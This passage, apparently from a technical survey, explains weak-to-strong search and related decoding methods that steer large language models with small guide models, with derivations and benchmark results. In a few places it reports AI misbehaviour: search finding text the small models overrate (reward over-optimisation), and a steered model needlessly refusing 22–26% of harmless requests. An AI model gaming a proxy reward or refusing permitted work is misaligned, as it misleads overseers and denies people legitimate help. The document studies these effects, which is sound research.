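Unlike MODPO, weak-to-strong search does not change the parameters of the model that writes the answers. This large model generates several candidate continuations of an answer. Two small models, one tuned on preferences and one untuned, each assign a log-probability to every candidate. The search scores the candidates by the difference between the two log-probabilities and continues from the best. Zhou and colleagues presented the method at NeurIPS 2024, a leading machine-learning conference.

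### Splitting a reward over tokens

An ordinary reward model scores only finished answers. It gives a 300-token answer one score after the language model has chosen every token, and that score doesn't show which choices mattered.

The identity behind DPO expresses the reward as $\beta$ times a log-probability difference, plus a constant for the prompt. A language model's probability for a text is the product of its probabilities for the successive tokens, so the logarithm is a sum:

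$$r(x,y) = \beta \sum_{t} \log \frac{\pi^*(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

Here $\pi^*$ is the tuned small model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the untuned one, $y_t$ is token number $t$ and $y_{<t}$ is everything before it. A term is positive if preference training made the token more likely and negative if less likely.

These terms can show which words matter. In *From r to Q*, Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024) trained a model with DPO on preferences between whole summaries of Reddit posts, with no labels for individual words. They then altered a correct summary of a job offer, raising the salary from 38k to 250k and turning an entry-level position into a management one. The token scores changed noticeably at both errors and barely changed elsewhere. This was a qualitative check on a few examples. The scores also depend on when training stops.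 In *Se-DPO* (2026), the 20% of tokens with the largest scores at earlier stages overlapped only partly with the top 20% at the end.

### Why the running sum estimates a value

In most search problems, the reward collected so far predicts the final total poorly. For example, a chess player who has won a pawn can still lose the game. The running sum of log-probability differences is more reliable because it already accounts for the rest of the answer.

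To see why, let $y'$ be an unfinished answer and let $z$ stand for any way of finishing it. Define the value of $y'$ as

$$V(x,y') = \beta \log \sum_{z} \pi_{\text{ref}}(z \mid x,y')\, e^{r(x,y'z)/\beta}$$

This value is the highest average reward after subtracting the KL penalty that any model could achieve by finishing the answer from $y'$. The tuned model achieves it if it is the best model for $r$. Before the first token, the value is $V(x) = \beta \log Z(x)$, and for a finished answer it is the reward.

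The tuned model's probability of writing $y'$ is the total probability of all the answers that begin with $y'$. Substituting the formula for the best model gives

$$\pi^*(y' \mid x) = \sum_z \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y'z \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y'z)/\beta}}{Z(x)} = \pi_{\text{ref}}(y' \mid x)\, \frac{e^{V(x,y')/\beta}}{e^{V(x)/\beta}}$$

Taking logarithms and rearranging,

$$\beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y' \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y' \mid x)} = V(x,y') - V(x)$$

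All candidates for a prompt share the same $V(x)$, so ranking them by log-probability difference ranks them by value. The factor $\beta$ changes the scale but not the order. The same formula covers finished and unfinished answers, so the two can be compared directly. Zhou and colleagues reach this result by treating each token as an action in a reinforcement-learning problem, following Rafailov and colleagues.

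As an invented example with $\beta = 1$, suppose the untuned model starts an answer in one of two ways, each half the time. A bold opening leads to an excellent answer (reward 3) or a useless one (reward 0) with equal probability. A plain opening always leads to a mediocre answer (reward 1). The bold opening has a value of $\log(0.5e^3 + 0.5) \approx 2.36$, the plain one has a value of 1, and the prompt has a value of about 1.89. After the opening, the log-probability difference is $+0.46$ for the bold start and $-0.89$ for the plain one. By the end of a bold answer, the total difference rises to 1.11 if the answer is excellent or falls to $-1.89$ if it is useless.

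The bold opening's value is well above 1.5, the plain average of its two outcomes, because the tuned model would write the excellent ending about 95% of the time after opening boldly.

The identity doesn't require perfect training. In *An Emulator for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models using Small Language Models*, Mitchell, Rafailov and colleagues (2023) point out that any fine-tuned model is the best model for the reward given by its own log-probability difference. The running sum is always an exact value for that reward, but whether the reward matches what people want is an open question.

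Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues (2025) prove in *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* that this consistency helps when a model samples each token in proportion to its estimated value. A separately trained value function can contradict itself from one token to the next, and small errors can then accumulate over a long answer. Errors don't accumulate this way when the estimate is the exact value for some reward, even a slightly wrong one. The proof does not extend to a search that keeps only the top candidates.

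### One pair for the reward, another model for the text

In ordinary preference training, the reference model that appears in the reward is also the model that training starts from. Weak-to-strong search separates these two roles. It aims for

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{base}}\big) \le \epsilon$$

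where $\pi_{\text{base}}$ is the large frozen model and $\epsilon$ limits how far the steered text may depart from what that model would normally write. The small pair defines what counts as good, and the large model supplies the language and the knowledge. Nothing in the formula requires them to be related, so one pair can steer many models. In one set of experiments, a pair of GPT-2 models with 124 million parameters each steered Llama-3-8B, which is about 65 times larger. Zhou and colleagues use the name "weak-to-strong search" when the guiding models are smaller than the model they steer.

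Developers who publish a model trained with DPO often also publish the version from just before that step, so a suitable pair may already exist. Zhou and colleagues reused two such pairs. In each, the earlier version had already been fine-tuned on example answers, so both models could follow the expected format and the difference between them mostly reflected preferences. Zhou and colleagues leave open whether the method would work if the earlier version had no fine-tuning at all.

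Separating the roles can make the search misjudge partial answers, because the value $V(x,y')$ is the reward the small tuned model could get by finishing the answer, but the large model will finish it. Suppose the large model in the example above follows the bold opening with an excellent ending only one time in five. Its average reward after the bold opening is 0.6, which is worse than the 1 it would get from the plain one, but the small models still score the bold opening higher. The search might also discard the beginning of a solution that the large model could complete but the small model could not.

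Sampling several continuations reduces the damage. If the search draws four endings for the bold opening and keeps the best, it finds an excellent one 59% of the time, and the average reward rises to about 1.8. Each new round also scores text that the large model has already written, so less of the score depends on a forecast. Still, Rohatgi and colleagues show that beam search can fall short even with exact values, and that methods designed to maximise reward sometimes get lower reward than methods designed for sampling.

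### Chunk-level beam search

The search algorithm has three settings: the number of partial answers to keep ($W$, the beam width), the number of continuations to sample for each ($K$), and the length of a continuation in tokens ($L$). It runs as follows:

1. Start with $W$ copies of the prompt, each with an empty answer.
2. For each partial answer, sample $K$ continuations of $L$ tokens from the large model. Leave any finished answer as it is.
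3. Score all $WK$ candidates by the log-probability difference of the small models, counted from the first token of the answer.
4. Keep the $W$ candidates with the highest scores and discard the rest.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until every answer kept is finished, then return the one with the highest score.

Here is one round with $W = K = 2$. The large model has continued one partial answer in two ways, A and B, and another in two ways, C and D. The small models give these log-probabilities for the whole of each text so far:

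| Candidate | Tuned model | Untuned model | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −20 | −24 | 4 |
| B | −15 | −16 | 1 |
| C | −30 | −35 | 5 |
| D | −18 | −17 | −1 |

The search keeps C and A, even though both small models give C the lowest probability of the four. A search for the most likely text under the tuned model would have kept B and D instead. The search selects C because preference training made it about 148 times ($e^5$) more likely, and D less likely.

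Ignoring the small models' absolute probabilities makes sense when the large model is stronger than they are. The large model may use a rare name or a fact that neither small model has learned. Both small models then give the text a low probability for the same reason, and the subtraction removes most of the penalty.

Each partial answer kept one descendant in this round, but that isn't guaranteed. If D had scored 4.5, both survivors would have come from the second partial answer, and the search would have dropped the first one for good.

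### Best-of-N and ordinary beam search as special cases

With $W = 1$, $K = N$ and no limit on the chunk length, the search is best-of-N, with answers scored by the log-probability difference instead of a separate reward model. With a finite $L$, the search can drop a bad answer after a few tokens and use the saved computation on a better one.

At the other extreme, with $L = 1$ and $K = \infty$, the search tries every token in the vocabulary at each step, as token-level beam search does. The candidates then include tokens the large model would almost never generate, and some of them may score well. The search would need an explicit KL penalty to exclude them, which requires the large model's probabilities. Chunk-level beam search doesn't need this penalty because it samples every candidate from the large model, which loosely limits the KL divergence.

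We can calculate how loose it is for $W = 1$. Choosing once among 16 complete answers moves the output by a KL divergence of at most 1.8, by the best-of-N formula. The divergences of successive chunks add up, so choosing among 16 continuations for each of ten chunks gives up to 18. Shorter chunks and more candidates therefore steer the output more strongly. Zhou and colleagues warn that this can go too far, because text may score very well with the small models without being better.

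Rafailov and colleagues saw signs of this in a related search. They ran beam search on a DPO-trained model using only that model's own probabilities, which in theory amounts to searching for high reward with the KL penalty included. Keeping five candidates raised the win rate against reference summaries by 10 to 15 percentage points. With more than five, the summaries became much longer and the win rate fell.

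### Computing cost

The large model writes $WK$ continuations for each stretch of text kept in the answer, so it generates about $WK$ times as many tokens as for one ordinary answer. Best-of-N with $N = WK$ generates about the same number. For general instructions, Zhou and colleagues used $W = K = 4$ with models of 7 and 8 billion parameters, which multiplies the tokens by about 16, and $W = K = 2$ with models of 70 billion, which multiplies them by about 4.

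The small models add to this computation, although they only score text. A model can score a whole chunk in one parallel pass but must generate it one token at a time. If arithmetic is roughly proportional to model size, two 7-billion-parameter models add about 20% to the arithmetic for each candidate from a 70-billion-parameter model, and 200% for each candidate from a 7-billion-parameter model. One steered answer then takes roughly 5 times the arithmetic of an ordinary answer with the 70-billion-parameter model and 48 times with the 7-billion-parameter model. The method is most efficient when the size gap is large, which is also when training the large model directly would take the most computation.

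With longer chunks, the search pauses less often for scoring but discards bad text later. Zhou and colleagues used 5-token chunks for short summaries and film reviews, and 30-token chunks for general instructions. For long mathematical reasoning, *Value-Guided Search for Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) compared beam widths using 4,096-token blocks scored by a small trained value model.

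### Models with other vocabularies and models behind an API

Language models divide text into tokens in different ways. Llama-3, for instance, uses a different vocabulary from the Llama-2 tokenizer that all the ready-made small models shared. Weak-to-strong search can work despite this difference because it scores text rather than a particular sequence of tokens. The program converts the large model's tokens into plain text, re-encodes it in the small models' vocabulary, and scores it.

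A chunk may end in the middle of a word, which the small models could encode unusually. This affects both models, so the subtraction should remove part of the error. Any remaining effect should last only one round, because the models score the whole text again in the next round, when the word is complete.

The search never uses the large model's parameters or probabilities. It only has to send the model a prompt with a partial answer and receive a continuation, which some commercial services allow. Zhou and colleagues steered OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct this way.

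They used chunks of 100 tokens because the service does not store its internal calculations between calls, so it has to process the prompt and partial answer again each time. For a 400-token answer to a 100-token prompt, the service processes 1,000 tokens of input over four calls for each line of continuation with chunks of 100, compared with 23,800 tokens over 80 calls with chunks of 5.

Some services don't allow this kind of steering. In *Tuning Language Models by Proxy*, Liu, Han and colleagues (2024) used a chat version of GPT-3.5 whose interface always began a new turn and could not continue a partial answer. With an interface like that, a developer could use the small models only for best-of-N.

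### Emulated fine-tuning and proxy tuning

Two earlier methods use the same pair of small models but apply the difference directly to the large model's choice of each token. Mitchell and colleagues at Stanford introduced emulated fine-tuning in 2023. Liu and colleagues at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI followed in January 2024 with proxy tuning, which uses the same formula. (Alisa Liu, their first author, is not one of the Lius on the Shanghai papers.) The steered model picks its next token with probability

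$$\tilde\pi(y_t \mid x,y_{<t}) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{base}}(y_t \mid x,y_{<t}) \left(\frac{\pi^*(y_t \mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid x,y_{<t})}\right)^{\alpha}$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength of the guidance and is normally 1. The logarithm of the ratio is the token's term in the sum at the start of this section, so each token gains or loses probability according to how much it changes the value.

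Mitchell and colleagues illustrate this with a question about where the cellist Yo-Yo Ma was born. The large pretrained model has learned the facts but may give a year instead of a place. The small tuned model answers with a place, as the user wants, but not reliably the right one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the large model gives "1955" a probability of 0.6, "Paris" 0.3 and "Boston" 0.1. The small untuned model gives them 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, and the small tuned model 0.02, 0.49 and 0.49. Multiplying the large model's probabilities by the ratio of the tuned to the untuned model's, then rescaling, gives 0.03 for "1955", 0.73 for "Paris" and 0.24 for "Boston". The year becomes unlikely, while Paris remains three times as likely as Boston because each small model gives the two cities equal probability.

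This approach generates only one answer, running the large model and each of the two small models once per token. Mitchell and colleagues made it up to about 2.5 times faster, without changing the output, by having the small tuned model generate several tokens at a time, which the other models then check together.

Liu and colleagues used the 7-billion-parameter chat and pretrained versions of Llama-2 to steer the 70-billion-parameter pretrained model. This closed 88% of the gap between the large pretrained model and its own chat version, averaged over tests of instruction following, arithmetic, toxicity and truthfulness. The share of toxic outputs fell from 67% to zero. Arithmetic accuracy rose from 9.6% to 32.0%, compared with 51.8% for the large chat version. Steering worked less well for programming, where the steered large model scored below the small tuned model on its own in three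 of four comparisons.

The formula multiplies probabilities token by token, so all three models must share a vocabulary and the large model's probabilities must be available. The GPT-3.5 service returned only the five most likely tokens and could not continue a partial answer, so Liu and colleagues could test the method there only on multiple-choice questions. On questions about recent events, guidance from a small model trained on relevant news articles raised accuracy from 54.2% to 56.5%.

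*Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time* (2025) has since made the vocabulary requirement less of an obstacle by applying proxy tuning to bytes instead of tokens. Its steered Llama 3.1 model outperformed both the unsteered model and the small tuned one. The method still requires access to the large model's probabilities.

Weighting every complete answer from the large model by its probability ratio under the small models defines a distribution over answers. To reproduce that distribution one token at a time, a program would have to multiply each token's weight by the average ratio of everything the large model might write afterwards. Both families of methods leave out this average. If the large model were identical to the untuned model, the average would always be 1 and the formula above would be exact at $\alpha = 1$. For any other large model, it can differ from 1 and would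 take too much computation to calculate.

In the example of the two openings, suppose the large model starts boldly half the time and then writes the excellent ending one time in five. The average ratio is 0.46 after a bold start and 1 after a plain start. Emulated fine-tuning would start boldly 80% of the time, but the correct figure is 64%. It writes a single answer and cannot drop a bold start that turns out badly, as weak-to-strong search can.

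Emulated fine-tuning can produce text that the large model would almost never write on its own. Liu and colleagues trained a small model to put four hash signs before its final answer to arithmetic problems, and over 99.7% of the steered large model's answers then had them too. Weak-to-strong search, by contrast, can only choose among the samples it draws. If a large model begins a refusal in one of every hundred continuations of a dangerous request, a set of 16 samples contains a refusal only about 15% of the time. The rest of the time, the search cannot choose a refusal in that round, however highly the small models would score one.

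## Does guidance from weaker models improve a stronger one?

In the published tests, weak-to-strong search usually improved the large model it steered. The gains were large on two simple writing tasks and modest, about 3 to 5 percentage points, in following general instructions. Part of the improvement came from sampling several outputs and choosing among them, as best-of-N does.

### Film reviews and summaries

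Zhou and colleagues began with two tasks, continuing a film review in a positive tone and summarising a Reddit post. They scored the results of each task with a reward model in place of human judges. For reviews, the reward was a sentiment classifier's log-odds that the text was positive. For summaries, it was the score from a version of Llama 2 7B fine-tuned on human comparisons. On validation data, the classifier was 93% accurate and the summary model 74%, so the summary scores are a much rougher guide to what people would prefer.

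The researchers used these reward models to label pairs of texts. They fine-tuned GPT-2 (124 million parameters) on both texts in each pair to produce the untuned model, then trained that model with DPO to produce the tuned one. The two small models steered GPT-2 Large (774 million parameters), GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion), Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B. The four larger models were pretrained but had not been trained to follow instructions, so the review prompt included a short introduction and the summary prompt included two examples.

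On summaries, weak-to-strong search beat the other steering methods by a wide margin and nearly matched direct fine-tuning of the large models. On reviews, it came second to emulated fine-tuning, which adjusts the probability of every token. That comparison covered only the two larger GPT-2 models, because emulated fine-tuning requires models that share a vocabulary. Zhou and colleagues reported the best of five strength settings for emulated fine-tuning but used one fixed setting for the search ($W = K = 4$ and $L = 5$). The search, however, generates about 16 times as much text.

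Zhou and colleagues suggest that changing single tokens, such as "hate" to "love", can be enough to make a review positive, but that improving a summary requires changing longer stretches of text, which the search can compare as a whole.

### Sampling more or searching better?

Zhou and colleagues report results for a grid of $W$ and $K$ values. When $K = 1$, the search gives each partial answer one continuation and never discards any, so $W = 16$ and $K = 1$ amounts to best-of-16. Best-of-16 takes about as much text from the large model as a search with $W = K = 4$, so the difference between their scores shows what the search gains by discarding bad text early.

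| Task and steered model | One ordinary answer | Best-of-16 | Search, $W = K = 4$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews, GPT-2 XL | 1.77 | 3.57 | 4.52 |
| Reviews, Llama 2 7B | 1.86 | 3.12 | 4.05 |
| Summaries, GPT-2 XL | −0.87 | −0.22 | 0.63 |
| Summaries, Llama 2 7B | 0.65 | 1.08 | 1.61 |

A reward of 1.77 corresponds to an 85% probability that a review is positive, and a reward of 4.52 to about 99%. Searching in chunks accounts for 35% to 42% of the total gain on reviews and slightly more than half of the gain on summaries.

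The tuned GPT-2 scored 4.6 on reviews on its own, and neither steered model in the table scored higher. A larger model may still write a better review, but the reward measures only how positive the text is. Summaries are a better test of whether a weak model can help a stronger one. According to Zhou and colleagues, all the large models except GPT-2 Large already summarised better than the tuned GPT-2, and its guidance improved them further.

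The best way to divide 16 continuations also depended on the task. For reviews, keeping only one or two partial answers and trying many continuations of each worked well. For summaries, keeping eight partial answers with two continuations each gave the best results, 1.01 for GPT-2 XL and 1.65 for Llama 2 7B. Zhou and colleagues think that keeping several partial answers helps the search avoid committing to an opening that looks good but leads to a poor summary. Short chunks suited reviews, and intermediate lengths suited summaries.

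When the search kept only one partial answer, sampling more continuations per round eventually made summaries worse. GPT-2 XL scored 0.15 with four continuations, 0.02 with eight and −0.20 with 16, the last barely better than best-of-16. Llama 2 7B showed a smaller decline. The search was probably finding text that the small models scored too highly. *Alignment-Aware Decoding* (2025) similarly reports that more beams did not always improve the text with a related token-level reward.

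The reward model for summaries can overrate text too. In one published example, a woman asks for advice about her boyfriend, a busy physician. The search with GPT-2 XL produced a summary that calls him "very talented", which the post never does. The reward model gave this summary 3.04 and the directly fine-tuned model's summary 1.85.

### General instructions

AlpacaEval 2.0, the 805-prompt benchmark from the answer-length experiments, is a harder test. GPT-4 Turbo judges each model's answers against its own, and the win rates below are length-controlled. This time Zhou and colleagues steered models that could already follow instructions, and reused two pairs of 7-billion-parameter models as guides. The tuned models in these pairs were Zephyr-7B-beta, with a win rate of 13.20%, and Tulu-2-DPO-7B, with 9.46%.

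| Steered model | Unsteered | Zephyr, best-of-N | Zephyr, search | Tulu, best-of-N | Tulu, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 10.08 | 13.11 | 13.65 | 11.60 | 13.16 |
| Llama 2 70B Chat | 16.18 | 17.57 | 19.10 | 16.73 | 19.04 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 22.92 | 25.35 | 27.17 | 22.42 | 25.96 |
| Llama 3 70B Instruct | 34.42 | 36.60 | 37.92 | 35.96 | 39.09 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | 16.00 | 19.59 | 20.07 | 18.60 | 19.80 |

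Best-of-N used 16 samples for the 7- and 8-billion-parameter models and four for the others, to match the search.

Llama 3 70B improved by 4.67 points with Tulu guidance, even though its win rate was already more than three times Tulu's. The guide can write poor answers itself, as long as preference training changes it in a way that helps rank the large model's answers. A guide's own score is a poor predictor of how well it will steer a larger model. Preference training raised Tulu's length-controlled win rate by only 0.43 points, from 9.03%, yet Tulu improved Llama 3 70B more than Zephyr did.

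Before length correction, Llama 3 70B's win rate rose more, by 6.3 points with Zephyr and 7.6 with Tulu, so some of that larger gain probably came from longer answers.

Searching without a guide did not have the same effect. Zhou and colleagues ran the large models with ordinary beam search, which looks for text to which the model itself assigns high probability. Llama 3 70B's win rate rose by half a point and Llama 3 8B's fell by a point. Emulated fine-tuning, which they could apply only to the two Llama 2 models, changed win rates by about a point or less.

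The guide strongly affected how much chunk-level search added to best-of-N. With Zephyr, best-of-N gained an average of 2.5 points across the five models, and chunk-level search added another 1.1. With Tulu, the averages were 1.1 and 2.3. On Llama 3 8B, best-of-16 with Tulu lowered the win rate by half a point, but chunk-level search raised it by 3 points.

In Zhou and colleagues' Zephyr experiments, best-of-N improved all five large models, and in four cases the result was better than both the unsteered model and the guide. These results do not fit their description of best-of-N as mostly interpolating between the weak and strong models, with little or no improvement over the strong one.

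### The API model and statistical uncertainty

For gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, the API model, most of the gain came from best-of-4. The search added another 0.48 points with Zephyr and 1.20 with Tulu, equivalent to about four and ten of the 805 prompts. Zhou and colleagues nevertheless describe the search as "significantly outperforming" best-of-N on this model. The small difference may result from the 100-token chunks, which give the search few chances to discard bad text.

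Zhou and colleagues report standard deviations for the review and summary experiments but no uncertainty for AlpacaEval 2.0. In the conference version's checklist, they explain that they could not afford to repeat the AlpacaEval tests, which cost about five dollars each.

If every comparison were a plain win or loss, a win rate near 20% on 805 prompts would have a standard error of about 1.4 points. Comparing two methods on the same prompts removes some of this noise, but each method also samples its answers at random. A single run therefore cannot establish an advantage of 0.48 or 1.20 points. A developer using this API could reasonably choose best-of-4, which is simpler and avoids sending partial answers back to the service.

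The evidence for the search is stronger when we consider all the models together. It beat best-of-N in all ten combinations of large model and guide. If the two methods were equally good, ten independent comparisons would all favor the search about once in a thousand times. The true chance is higher because these comparisons share prompts, guides and a judge. Zhou and colleagues also scored the answers with two reward models, UltraRM-13B and Starling-RM-34B, and the search scored higher than best-of-N on both in all ten cases.

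However, the reward models did not always rank the methods in the same order as GPT-4 Turbo. When Tulu guided Llama 2 70B, both reward models scored emulated fine-tuning higher than the search, although its win rate in GPT-4 Turbo's judgments was 2.5 points lower. The reward model scores contradict the paper's statement that the search did best on every metric.

### How this differs from OpenAI's experiments

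The name "weak-to-strong search" alludes to weak-to-strong generalization, which OpenAI researchers introduced in 2023. They wanted to know how people could supervise models more capable than themselves, so they studied an analogous problem by training a strong model on a weak model's labels. *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2024) describes how GPT-4 became more accurate than GPT-2 after being fine-tuned only on GPT-2's labels. Perhaps GPT-4 could work out the task even though the labels were imperfect.

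Those experiments update the strong model's parameters and test whether it becomes more accurate than its teacher. In weak-to-strong search, the strong model stays frozen. The relevant comparison is with the same model unsteered, since Llama 3 70B was far ahead of both guides before any steering and surpassing them would mean little.

The quality of the weak signal also differs. OpenAI's strong model learned from labels that included the weak model's mistakes, and the researchers could check it against true answers. In the GPT-2 experiments, Zhou and colleagues trained the guide on labels from the same reward model they later used for scoring, so the guide had good information about the target. AlpacaEval 2.0 scores responses by a judge's preferences, without true answers to check against. A higher score there shows that weak models can help a strong one match those preferences, but not that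 they can supervise it on problems they cannot solve themselves.

In a preliminary experiment closer to OpenAI's approach, Zhou and colleagues used the log-probability difference between the two small GPT-2 models as a reward to train two larger models with PPO on film reviews. Giving the reward every few tokens, instead of once at the end, sped up training and raised scores on the true reward. They report weak-to-strong generalization here too.

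Other researchers have continued to train strong models with weak ones. *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2025) uses 3-billion-parameter models to align Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama 3 8B Instruct, and compares its method with other ways of training from weak supervision. The paper therefore offers little evidence about steering a frozen model.

### Tests by other researchers

*W2S-AlignTree* (Ding, Wang and colleagues, 2025), from Xi'an Jiaotong University, comes closest to an independent replication, using weak-to-strong search as a baseline for its own tree-search method. Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct (tuned) and Llama-3.2-1B (untuned) guided eight models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on instructions from OASST1, a public conversation dataset, and two reward models scored the answers.

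Weak-to-strong search beat ordinary generation on five of the eight models according to one reward model, and on six according to the other. It beat best-of-N equally often. These results support the original findings, but the gains were less consistent than Zhou and colleagues reported.

The results were best for the chat or Instruct versions of Qwen2.5, Llama 3 and Llama 2 and for the DPO version of Tulu 2. Two reward models scored each model, and the search improved seven of the eight scores for these four. It improved four of six for the three pretrained models. It lowered both scores for Tulu 2 7B, which had been fine-tuned on instructions but not with DPO. Zhou and colleagues argued that a model must be able to follow instructions before being steered on such a task. In these results, however, that ability alone did not guarantee an improvement.

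The guides may also have contributed to the mixed results. Llama-3.2-1B is a pretrained model with no fine-tuning, a case that Zhou and colleagues had not tested. The instruction-tuned version differs from it in what it learned about conversation format as well as preferences. The experiment shows that such guides can help, but it did not compare the untuned model with a fine-tuned version of it in the same role, so it cannot show how much using an untuned model matters.

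Ding and colleagues also repeated the review and summary tasks, using GPT-2 guides. On reviews with Qwen2.5-7B, the search scored 4.36, second to their own method at 4.79. On summaries, the search did not improve Llama 2 7B Chat, and ordinary generation came second to their method.

These comparisons may understate how well the baselines perform, because researchers usually put more effort into their own method. The main text also gives the score for choosing among complete answers as a ratio of log-probabilities, while the appendix gives the usual difference. Because log-probabilities are negative, the ratio would tend to favour the wrong answers. The ratio is probably a misprint, but if the code used it for the baselines, their scores would be too low.

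No one appears to have published a test of weak-to-strong search on a model released in 2025 or 2026. The newest model that Ding and colleagues steered was Qwen2.5-7B, from 2024. Current models have had much more preference training, so small guide models from 2023 may improve them little, but developers could now use better small models as guides.

*GenARM* (2024) compares guidance with direct training of the large model, which the AlpacaEval experiments did not do. It uses a different method, in which a 7-billion-parameter reward model scores each token to guide larger models in the Tulu 2 family. In head-to-head comparisons, guidance beat DPO training of the 7- and 13-billion-parameter models and did slightly worse than DPO training of the 70-billion-parameter model. So guidance from a small model can work nearly as well as training a much larger one, at least within one family of models.

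### Harmlessness and problems with checkable answers

Zhou and colleagues did not test harmlessness. They tested for positive reviews, good summaries and, with AlpacaEval 2.0, general answer quality. They also did not test adversarial prompts, which are written to trick a model into giving a harmful answer. Such prompts could trick the guides as well as the large model. If one makes the small tuned model favour a harmful answer, the search will steer the large model towards it.

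*ALIGNBEAM* (2026) shows that a small model can pass on some caution, though its method mixes the models' token probabilities and can use another language model as a judge. A Qwen2.5-7B base model scored 80.2% on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, with a safety-trained guide of 500 million parameters, and 98.2% with a 7-billion-parameter guide. The researchers attribute the gap more to the guides' calibration than to their size.

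That caution extended to harmless requests. In the paper's main comparison, the steered model refused 94.4% of the harmful requests in AdvBench, but also 22.3% of the harmless requests in OR-Bench-Hard and 26.0% of those in another benign set. A fair test of weak-to-strong search on harmlessness would also have to measure needless refusals.

Zhou and colleagues also did not test mathematics or programming, where answers can be checked. They ask whether guidance could improve a model on such tasks or only adapt its existing skills to people's preferences. A small model may rank a clear, confident but wrong solution above a correct one that it cannot follow, and the search would then discard the correct one.

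## What did the laboratory's later decoding methods improve?

Weak-to-strong search uses one signal, the log-probability difference between two small models, to decide which chunks of text to keep. Integrated Value Guidance, from September 2024, uses a trained value function for that decision and the log-probability difference to adjust individual tokens. In early 2025, Test-Time Preference Optimization had the large model revise finished drafts according to written advice, and Iterative Value Function Optimization made trained value functions more accurate. By July 2025, the laboratory was also using value functions to guide its own model, SafeWork-R1.

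### One signal for tokens and another for chunks

Zhixuan Liu and colleagues call the log-probability difference an implicit value function because it comes from two language models that were not trained to estimate values. An explicit value function is a network trained to take a prompt and an unfinished answer and output a number.

Integrated Value Guidance uses both. While the large model writes a chunk, the program adjusts each token's probability as in emulated fine-tuning. It takes the ratio of the token's probabilities under the small tuned and untuned models, raises that ratio to a power $\alpha$, and multiplies the large model's probability by the result.

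When the chunk is complete, the trained value function $V_\theta$ scores each candidate from its first token:

$$\text{score}(x, y_{\le t}) = V_\theta(x, y_{\le t})$$

The search keeps the highest-scoring candidates and continues from them, as in chunk-level beam search.

To train the value function, Liu and colleagues first train or borrow an ordinary reward model $r$, which scores complete answers. They then minimise

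$$\ell(\theta) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{t=1}^{|y|} \big(V_\theta(x, y_{\le t}) - r(x,y)\big)^2$$

The value function is trained to predict the reward of the whole answer from each partial answer, from the first token onwards. Answers in the training data can share a beginning but end differently, so minimising the squared error teaches the value function the average reward of the answers that share each beginning.

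The log-probability difference gives a more optimistic estimate. In the earlier example, the small untuned model follows a bold opening with an excellent ending (reward 3) or a useless one (reward 0) equally often. The log-probability difference gives this opening a value of 2.36, because the tuned model would nearly always produce the excellent ending. A value function trained on the untuned model's answers would give it 1.5. If the large model produces the excellent ending only one time in five, the true average is 0.6. A value function trained on the large model's own answers would give that figure. Liu and colleagues instead trained theirs on answers from existing preference datasets, so it estimated the reward expected if the writers of those answers had continued the text.

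### Which signal suits which job?

Liu and colleagues chose these roles after testing both signals in each. Their first experiments repeated the film-review and summary tasks, using GPT-2 guides to steer three larger GPT-2 models. When used to rank chunks, the trained value function helped a great deal on both tasks, and the log-probability difference helped less. When used to adjust tokens, the log-probability difference made reviews much more positive, but the trained value function had little effect. This fits Zhou and colleagues' suggestion that single words can determine the tone of a review but not the quality of a summary.

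Integrated Value Guidance scored highest on both tasks. However, Liu and colleagues reported its best result from four settings of $\alpha$, while plain chunk search has no $\alpha$ to tune.

They then tested the pairings on AlpacaEval 2.0. The table gives length-controlled win rates with Tulu guidance, in which the Tulu 2 pair adjusts the tokens. For the value function, they took FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM, a reward model that did well on a public benchmark, and trained it further on UltraFeedback. The searches kept two partial answers and tried two 30-token continuations of each.

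| Steered model | Unsteered | Token adjustment only | Chunk search, log-probability difference | Chunk search, trained value function | Integrated Value Guidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 10.04 | 10.09 | 11.96 | 13.76 | 16.46 |
| Llama 2 70B Chat | 16.93 | 16.07 | 18.57 | 19.32 | 20.72 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 19.51 | 19.62 | 22.77 | 27.50 | 26.51 |
| Mixtral 8x7B Instruct | 25.58 | 25.32 | 28.62 | 32.49 | 33.75 |

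The full method raised Mistral 7B by 7 points and Mixtral by about 8. Most of the gain came from ranking chunks with the trained value function. Searching this way without token adjustment gained 8 points on Mistral, more than the full method, and 6.9 on Mixtral. It also beat best-of-4 with the same value function on all four models, including by 5.4 points on Mistral and 3.8 on Mixtral.

The Tulu comparison somewhat favors the value function, which came from a newer and probably stronger model than the log-probability difference did. In a second set of experiments, called Ultra guidance, Liu and colleagues built both signals from Llama 2 7B and UltraFeedback. The trained value function still ranked chunks better on all four models, so its advantage does not depend on a better starting model. The average margin was 2.3 points, compared with 2.8 under Tulu guidance.

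The evidence for adjusting tokens is weaker. On average across both sets of experiments, adding token adjustment to chunk search with the trained value function raised the two Llama 2 models' scores by 2.1 points and lowered Mistral's and Mixtral's by 0.4. Both pairs of guides were fine-tuned versions of Llama 2 7B, so their adjustments may suit other Llama 2 models better. A one-point difference on AlpacaEval can also be noise, and Liu and colleagues report no margins of error.

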